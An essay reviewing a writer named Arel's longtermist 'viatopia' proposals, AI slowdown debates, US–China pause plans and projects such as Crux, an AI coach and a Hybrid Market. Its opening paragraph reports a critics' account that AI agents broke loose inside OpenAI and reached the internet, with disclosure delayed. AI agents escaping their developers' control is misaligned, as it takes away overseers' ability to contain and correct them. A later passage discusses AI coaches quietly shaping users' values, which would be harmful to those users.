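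There is other evidence of the pressures that Arel mentions but largely sets aside. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post in favour of slower progress, describes the two leading companies as driven by market competition and the need to pay off their debts. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a recap published a year after the book of that name, write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. In their account, OpenAI did not begin to disclose this until the end of July, and its first announcements understated the problem. The three writers are among the industry's harshest critics, but the delay is a bad sign for a plan that relies on labs to tell policymakers early about frightening capabilities.

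An executive could also sincerely support a slow-down for safety without wanting a public process to decide the future, because he hopes his own company's vision will prevail. The weakest part of Arel's argument is the idea that labs will go back to serving the public once they have aligned AI. They will still have investors and rivals, and they will have more power than before.

Arel thinks the government of the United States matters most, because most leading AI development happens there. He wants governments to pay for useful applications that the market neglects, negotiate treaties, and set up something like Bell Labs, the American industrial research laboratory, to work on viatopia. He also imagines AI that searches through a huge number of possible treaties for one that every party would accept.

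Arel argues that existing democracies need more than a few extra safeguards because they were not designed for sudden acceleration, which would strengthen addictive products, profit-seeking and power-hungry groups along with everything else. He also recognises that a country which adopted viatopia alone might fall behind less restrained rivals, so he wants international cooperation. Viatopia would require companies and countries to agree on much more than the speed of AI development, and an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that even getting them to slow the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

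Members of the public could demand suitable policies, run for office, start companies and vote. Arel says they don't need to hear about the deep future or strange technologies, and that promising them a path to increasingly better futures is enough. This approach would probably win more support. But people who vote for better health care and longer lives have not thereby agreed to stay inside the solar system, or to give 99.99% of all resources to someone else. If they discover those terms later, they may reasonably feel tricked.

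### Maximisers, stagnation and moral progress

Three of the twelve obstacles Arel lists threaten the whole design. One is "competing maximizers", powerful groups that want as much as possible of something other than Deep Reflection. They are much harder to satisfy than people who want ordinary lives. Suppose two such groups each believe they have a 60% chance of winning total control. If they expect a fight to destroy nothing, each will hold out for at least 60% of the resources, and no division can satisfy both. If they expect it to destroy 30% of the resources, each should accept 42%, and they can make a deal. Compromise between maximizers therefore depends on how much they expect conflict to destroy and on whether each can make the other keep the agreement.

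Arel uses "stagnation" to mean a small group or a worldwide majority locking in its current values, or society drifting into poor values and never leaving them. His own proposals could add to this danger. He wants to improve schools, political systems, child-rearing and mental health care so that they promote moral growth, but anyone who took control of those institutions could use them to prevent it. Metatopia offers some protection because one society could stagnate while others kept changing, as long as nobody took control of the authority above them all.

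The remaining obstacle is how to measure and reward moral progress before we know which direction it should take. Some of the values Arel wants to promote, such as honesty and kindness, have wide appeal, but others, such as sensitivity to scale and concern for the deep future, are much closer to longtermists' outlook. A measure based on his list would count any shift toward his own values as progress. He also hopes that viatopia will make people more likely to endorse whatever strategy Deep Reflection produces. But if institutions train people to accept that strategy, their endorsement is only weak evidence that it is right.

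Arel's remarks on freedom suggest a better test, which is to ask people who have lived under two arrangements which they prefer. A metatopia would contain many such people. Their answers would be useful on questions like work, family and government, though living in a place also changes what people want from it. The test helps much less with how to use distant galaxies, because nobody will have tried both options. Arel thinks advanced AI will probably make all these obstacles solvable, but an AI asked to speed up moral progress would need the same missing measure.

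### Pace, power and "Plan A"

Although Arel's design needs time, he published nine reasons against a near-term AI slow-down on the forum LessWrong in September 2026. He had heard more arguments for a slow-down than against it and thought people should consider both sides. The nine reasons did not convince him, but they left him highly uncertain about when a slow-down would be best. He says a discussion with Katja Grace inspired an update he posted later.

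Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, does not share this uncertainty. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding the mistake of stopping too much, and that people are unlikely to forget to start again. *AI pause the case for ASAP* adds that a pause now would make later ones easier, because the mechanisms for pausing would already exist and the public would have seen that institutions can control technology. But a first pause could discredit the next if people thought it had achieved nothing. An early pause would also complicate matters for Arel, who wants AI to help with the reflection, because people would have more time to reflect but weaker AI tools to help them.

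Arel's clearest worry is about what governments might promise each other to get a slow-down. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes "Plan A", a proposal by the research group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would agree to pause progress in AI software at the brink of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's own concern is that what the two countries build during the pause could make the explosion much faster if they then lost control.

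On 29 August 2026 Arel wrote that such agreements might give an autocracy permanent power. He imagined China receiving a fraction of the universe, perhaps in proportion to its population, to use however it liked. A dictator could then rule as many as 10^52 future people. Arel found this deeply wrong even if their lives were worth living. He conceded that competition between states makes the problem hard to avoid, and asked whether anyone had a plan that would prevent permanent dictatorship without being much worse in some other way.

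Supporters of Plan A think the alternatives are worse. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States probably cannot do it alone. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) also quotes Amodei, who rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Arel also fears autocracies, but worries about what we might concede to avoid the race that Amodei fears losing.

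Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* predicts that rules like Plan A's would be a nuisance for the chip industry but otherwise have little effect on the balance between freedom and oppression. That may be right about chip rules, but Arel worries about what a ruler could do with a share of space that everyone else had promised to leave alone.

His fear becomes more serious as enforcement improves. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI would be weak at enforcing a deal at first but much stronger later, and reliable lie detection would make cheating very hard. This would help prevent war, but it would also bar outsiders from ever intervening to help people living under a dictator whose share the deal protects. The deal might also be made by only a few people. In an episode quoted in *AI 2040*, American and Chinese regulators disagree about AI that keeps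 learning after its release, and the American president and Xi Jinping settle it by bargaining and threatening each other.

All of this applies to Arel's existential compromise, which also guarantees shares of the future to groups with different aims. Such a guarantee is worth little unless someone can enforce it. If each group may do as it likes within its share, some shares may be dictatorships. Making the shares small doesn't solve this, because by Arel's figures even a 0.01% share could contain 10^48 people. If outsiders may intervene to protect the inhabitants, they need lasting power over every share, and whoever controls that power could become the permanent ruler Arel fears.

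He could reduce the danger by giving shares to individuals instead of states and guaranteeing everyone the right to leave, though someone would still have to enforce that right. Governments could also limit their first agreements to the pace of AI, make them expire unless renewed, and leave the division of space for later. This approach is close to MacAskill's convention and avoids promising anything to a dictator forever. The ban on leaving the solar system is harder to make temporary, because if it lapsed for even a year, someone could launch a probe that nobody could call back.

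## The projects Arel proposes and what has come of them

The fourth essay in Arel's series lists projects that people could begin before anyone negotiates a treaty or agrees to a viatopia. It starts with ways to find, train and equip researchers and ends with a new kind of market and a programme for raising children. An earlier version, *(outdated version) Shortlist of Longtermist Interventions* (Arel, 2025), put the market and the children's programme before his plan for choosing projects. Ten days later he moved them to the end, explaining that they would be a "heavy lift" to put into practice.

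### Why research tools come first

In *Building Cooperative Viatopia*, Arel responds to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, who distinguish two versions of longtermism. The minimal version calls for targeted work against technological threats to survival, and might cost less than 2% of GDP. Under the expansive version, people would consider the far future in nearly every decision, which could justify spending more than half of GDP on things like economic growth, space settlement and better institutions. Greaves and Tarsney find the arguments for the expansive version much more speculative. Arel takes their main worry to be that we can't reliably tell which broad projects improve the far future.

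Arel agrees that the technological threats deserve priority, but he thinks the worry is largely about missing information, which AI can help supply. Researchers could use AI to compare hundreds of broad projects, look for side effects and discard the fragile ones. He also likes tools because people can share them. If one person finds a way to do research 10% faster and everyone adopts it, the community might get 10% more done. He wants a central organisation for the field, a register of existing research, a database of funders, and a ranked list of questions for AI systems to answer as they become capable of it.

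This deals with part of the problem, because the makers of a research tool can find out within months whether anyone uses it and whether it saves time. A school reformer can learn much less about how a reform will affect people in the year 5000. The tool may also help people in AI safety even if work on viatopia turns out to be a mistake. But if nobody can tell which broad projects will help distant generations, better tools may only help researchers reach unreliable conclusions sooner.

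### The research pipeline

Arel's most detailed proposal is a procedure for choosing projects. He models it on Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that looks each year for the best ideas for new charities and helps people found them. His version would start with 200–300 ideas for improving the future and finish with plans for two to four new organisations.

| Stage | Ideas | Hours | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
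| 0 | – | 30 | Set the criteria, their weights and the grounds for dropping an idea |
| 1 | 200–300 | 50 | Collect ideas from reading, brainstorming and experts |
| 2 | about 50 | 120–150 | Make quick estimates of cost-effectiveness and check the evidence |
| 4 | about 10 | 100 | Interview experts and investigate the most serious doubts |
| 5 | about 5 | 250 | Write full reports |
| 6 | 2–4 | 5–30 | Write two-year launch plans |

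The hours total 555 to 610, or about 14 to 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. Arel calls the draft very rough, and it has no Stage 3, so it doesn't explain how 50 ideas become 10. Five hours on each of the 50 would add 250 hours.

Some of the other time allowances look short. At Stage 4, each idea gets about ten hours. Arel wants researchers to identify up to six doubts that could rule it out and spend 90 minutes on each. That could leave only one hour for interviewing an expert and challenging the idea's assumptions. At Stage 6, each launch plan gets 15 hours at most, although it should cover staff, funding and monthly milestones. Arel expects to use AI heavily, which could save a lot of time on reading and drafting but less on interviews.

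Before collecting any ideas, the researchers would set a "bar to beat". A project would have to raise the estimated chance of comprehensive reflection by X% without increasing existential risk. Arel leaves X blank, and any number would be hard to apply because comprehensive reflection will happen once at most, perhaps decades from now, and nobody can rerun history without the project. If a new fellowship raised the chance from 10% to 10.01%, even people who lived to see the outcome couldn't tell whether the fellowship had helped. The bar also doesn't measure whether anyone would act on the reflection, which Arel considers equally important.

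*CE: Rigorously prioritizing the top health security (biosecurity) ideas* describes Charity Entrepreneurship's 2022 research on health security, a difficult case, and argues that longtermist causes particularly need rigorous ranking. A careful ranking can expose bad assumptions even when the final numbers are guesses. But picking the highest of several hundred guesses favours those that are too high. If 300 ideas were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the top-ranked idea would on average look nearly three standard deviations better than it was. The later stages would correct this only if they brought in new evidence.

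Arel also proposes teaching the method in a 16-week fellowship, in which each participant would generate and assess 100 to 200 ideas. Some graduates would launch projects, and others would become researchers or run later cohorts. The organizers could at least count how many graduates go on to do such work.

### Crux

Crux is a website for sharing short arguments about what matters most. Dony Christie was developing it when the series came out, and Arel announced a soft launch on 14 January 2026 in *If researchers shared their #1 idea daily, we’d navigate existential challenges* (Arel, 2026). Each user may post one idea a day, of up to 1,111 words. Under the October plan, the idea should greatly affect survival or the quality of the future, bear on what people should do, and be new to most readers. Its title should state the claim, so readers can skim dozens of titles and open only the unfamiliar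 ones.

The plan also included ratings from 0 to 11, with more weight for users who had rated well in the past. Rating well meant giving an idea an early score that matched the one the community eventually settled on. A user who gave an idea a 9 would lose influence if the community settled on 4, even if she was right. The users with the most weight would also have the most say over where the community settled, so a shared mistake could reinforce itself. A forecasting site can avoid this because its users' predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. Crux has no similar check on its ratings, and it is meant to find ideas that most people have overlooked.

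LessWrong readers of *If researchers shared their #1 idea daily* had more practical doubts. One found the idea interesting but wrote that many important, unfinished ideas don't fit in a short statement. Another wanted forums flexible enough for users to add such a feature themselves, instead of needing a new website for each purpose. A third wrote that nobody wants to work through other people's unpolished thoughts, however good they are, because there is already too much to read.

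Arel had pledged to write a crux every day. His Forum profile shows another one later that day and then no posts until April, though he may have posted more on Crux itself. In a later comment, he said he had struggled to get people to use the site. He thought AI had made this kind of tool almost trivial to build, and that attracting users was now the main obstacle. That difficulty is a bigger problem for his plan than the doubts about ratings, since a shared map of ideas needs many contributors.

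The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* avoids that obstacle because nobody has to learn a new daily habit. The Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research, has listed the open question or possible change of mind in each of about 39 existing posts from the EA Forum and LessWrong. The project is also at an early stage, and its aim of finding questions that academic research could help to answer is narrower than Arel's.

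### Automated macrostrategy

Arel wants AI to do much more macrostrategy, which is research on the largest questions about what humanity should do, and he hopes that Crux will supply some of the data. His second post of 14 January, *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically* (Arel, 2026), describes the primary cruxes he wants the AI to find. These are the cruxes that, taken together, are enough to get everything else right, even if nobody works on the rest directly. The two he names at the highest level are preventing existential catastrophes and achieving deep reflection.

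At that level the claim is close to true by definition. As Arel now uses the term, deep reflection includes finding the best strategy and being likely to follow it, so the remaining questions would probably get good answers. It would be much more useful to know which attainable steps lead to deep reflection. Arel grants that this gets "mushy", and that several different sets of steps might be enough. One reader strongly expected that sorting cruxes into primary and secondary would not make them easier to identify.

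Arel proposed a way to automate such research in July 2024, in an essay that he says won an award. Researchers would build a library of workflows, each of which would split a strategic question into steps, give the steps to an AI model, and add checks for bias and bad reasoning. The AI would also run many simulations of how projects and circumstances might interact. Arel expects AI companies to use their best systems mainly to improve AI, so he wants strategy researchers to arrange early access to models and computing power. He reports that MacAskill supports the general idea and that Forethought may look into it.

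The simulations need numbers that nobody has. A hundred crucial considerations form 4,950 pairs, and a model of their interactions would need an assumption about each pair. Running it a million times would show precisely what those assumptions imply but wouldn't test whether they are correct. The simulations could still be useful if they revealed that a strategy fails under nearly every plausible assumption.

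The workflows may also go out of date. Arel appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat hand-designed ones. But many of his workflows would be designed by hand, and better models can increasingly plan their own steps. He partly anticipates this by suggesting that the systems should eventually design themselves. Early access to computing power would keep its value even if the workflows went out of date.

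### Human-AI symbiosis

Arel also wants people to improve alongside AI, so they can still make the important decisions. He would use AI to strengthen their values and wisdom first, then their wellbeing, then their ability to act. Users would give an AI coach a detailed record of their goals, habits and relationships, perhaps with recordings from a wearable device. The coach would help them live up to their aims, and other tools would let them explore moral outlooks, find collaborators or get therapy. People would share the prompts and methods that worked best.

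A coach that knows someone this well can also manipulate them. Arel wants people to clarify their own values, but a coach that predicts which goals they would endorse on reflection will also influence which ones they come to endorse. If a few companies supplied most of the coaches, they could shift the values of populations without anyone noticing. Users could protect themselves a little by consulting coaches from different companies and keeping their own records, though few people would do this.

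On 1 April 2026 Arel announced the launch of a "Human-AI Symbiosis Movement" as an April Fools' joke. It is a self-declared cult whose members have their AI hypnotise them daily and instil its will in them, and it measures their progress with secret benchmarks. Arel presents it as the cure for "AI psychosis", the delusions some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. The parody makes fun of the danger in his serious proposal and is not evidence that he has started the real project. He had also posted a joke the previous 1 April, about an "effective" sperm and egg bank.

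### The Good World Project

The Good World Project would ask ordinary people what kind of future they want. An AI would interview each person, aloud if they liked, about what they value and what frustrates them today. It would suggest possibilities, listen to objections and then write up the person's vision, perhaps as a story or a policy proposal. A wiki called Utopedia would split the visions into parts, such as a form of government or a technology, so that people could compare and recombine them. The project would feed promising parts into the research pipeline and supply many of the competing designs that Arel hopes will make leaders pause.

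Arel recognises that the AI might lead people toward particular answers. This could be hard to spot, because someone who has never described a future before may accept a fluent description that is mostly the AI's. If one model interviewed a million people, their visions might vary far less than the people do. The project could test for this by having two models interview the same participants separately. If the visions differed more between models than between people, they would reflect the models more than the participants.

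Arel also hopes that taking part will give people a stake in the result. Some would probably feel they had one, but most would find that the final plan differed from their own vision, and a vote on Utopedia would not bind anyone who hadn't taken part. He suggests starting with AI researchers, effective altruists and futurists, who are easy to reach. They would be good at testing the software, but they don't represent humanity as a whole.

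### A new market and better childhoods

The Hybrid Market would use AI to estimate and price every side effect of every transaction, good or bad, however far in the future. Organisations would earn a currency called "happies" in proportion to the value they created and pay penalties for harm. The currency's worth would depend on how much people's own sense of wellbeing improved over a given period, but the system would also reward public goods such as research and reductions in existential risk.

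Owners would have to keep renting their assets, an arrangement Arel compares to a Harberger tax. Under that tax, owners declare what their property is worth, pay tax on that amount, and must sell to anyone who offers it. At a rate of 5%, someone who declares a factory worth $1 million would pay $50,000 a year. Returns across the market would average zero, so money would flow from people who merely own things to people who create value.

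Whoever measured value would control this economy. Arel wants people to choose the measures through their investments, which gives more say to people with more to invest. The choice of measure matters even more when the far future is included. Using Arel's figure of 10^52 future lives, a loaf of bread that raised the risk of extinction by one part in 10^30 would destroy 10^22 lives in expectation. Nobody can measure a risk that small, yet it would outweigh everything else in the bread's price. If an AI revised its estimate of the risk to one part in 10^31, the charge would fall by nine-tenths.

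Arel thinks the market could work without state coordination, but someone would have to collect penalties from companies unwilling to pay. He also says the market probably needs AGI, or at least very good forecasting AI, so before AGI, people could do little more than design it and try small versions. A trial could price a few well-understood effects, such as pollution, and leave out the far future.

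The Children's Movement needs no new technology. Arel proposes therapists and advocates for every child, longer paid parental leave, free training for parents and teachers, better pay for childcare workers, and an end to physical and emotional abuse. Schools would also teach cooperation, careful reasoning and civic skills. He cites studies that found returns of $4 to $12 for every dollar spent on good early-childhood programmes, though he concedes that the studies are somewhat crude and look mainly at near-term results. They support spending on young children but don't show that the children will make wiser decisions about the far future.

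The timing is a bigger problem. A child born at the end of 2026 will turn 18 at the end of 2044. If AGI arrives in 2030, she will be three or four years old when people make the decisions that Arel cares about most. The programme could still matter if AGI comes late, or if a viatopia lasts for decades and her generation takes part in the reflection. Most of its measures would be worth considering for the children's sake anyway.

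### The response since October 2025

In October 2025 Arel said that he hoped to publish full essays on the Hybrid Market and the Children's Movement within a few days. He had planned to write twelve pages on the market but had time for only one. By late September 2026 he had posted neither essay on the Forum. Lack of funding may partly explain the delay. In May 2025 he had asked on the Forum whether any funding was available for work on the long-term future other than preventing existential risk.

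The list of projects scored highest of the four corrected essays, with 10 points of karma (the Forum's vote score) on Arel's profile on 23 September 2026. The only comment on the series was a summary that the Forum's staff had generated automatically. His June 2025 post on reflection had 19 points, and a 2022 post about wasting EA money had 47 when a mirror site copied the scores in January 2026. In March, the series page still described the essays as a competition entry and mentioned no result.

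The series' scores are low, but we can't conclude from them that readers examined the projects and rejected them. Arel posted all four essays within about two minutes, and by the Forum's estimate they take 91 minutes to read. Earlier versions had appeared ten days before, and each corrected essay opens with a warning about errors left by an AI ghostwriter. Many people may have stopped reading at that warning. Nearly all the criticism Arel received was about Crux, which he had announced in a short post and which people could try for themselves.

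Interest in the wider subject is easier to find. In October 2025, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) urged the movement to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including AI welfare, the concentration of human power and the governance of space. Arel has continued to write about this transition, publishing questions for a "New Enlightenment" in the age of AGI on 11 September 2026. Twelve days later, the post had 8 points and two comments.

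He has also begun work on one of the more modest projects from his list. In a 2026 comment congratulating the founder of a new space governance organisation, Arel mentioned that he was designing a "flourishing futures fellowship". He had been working on its space module that day and planned to ask the founder for feedback on the curriculum.
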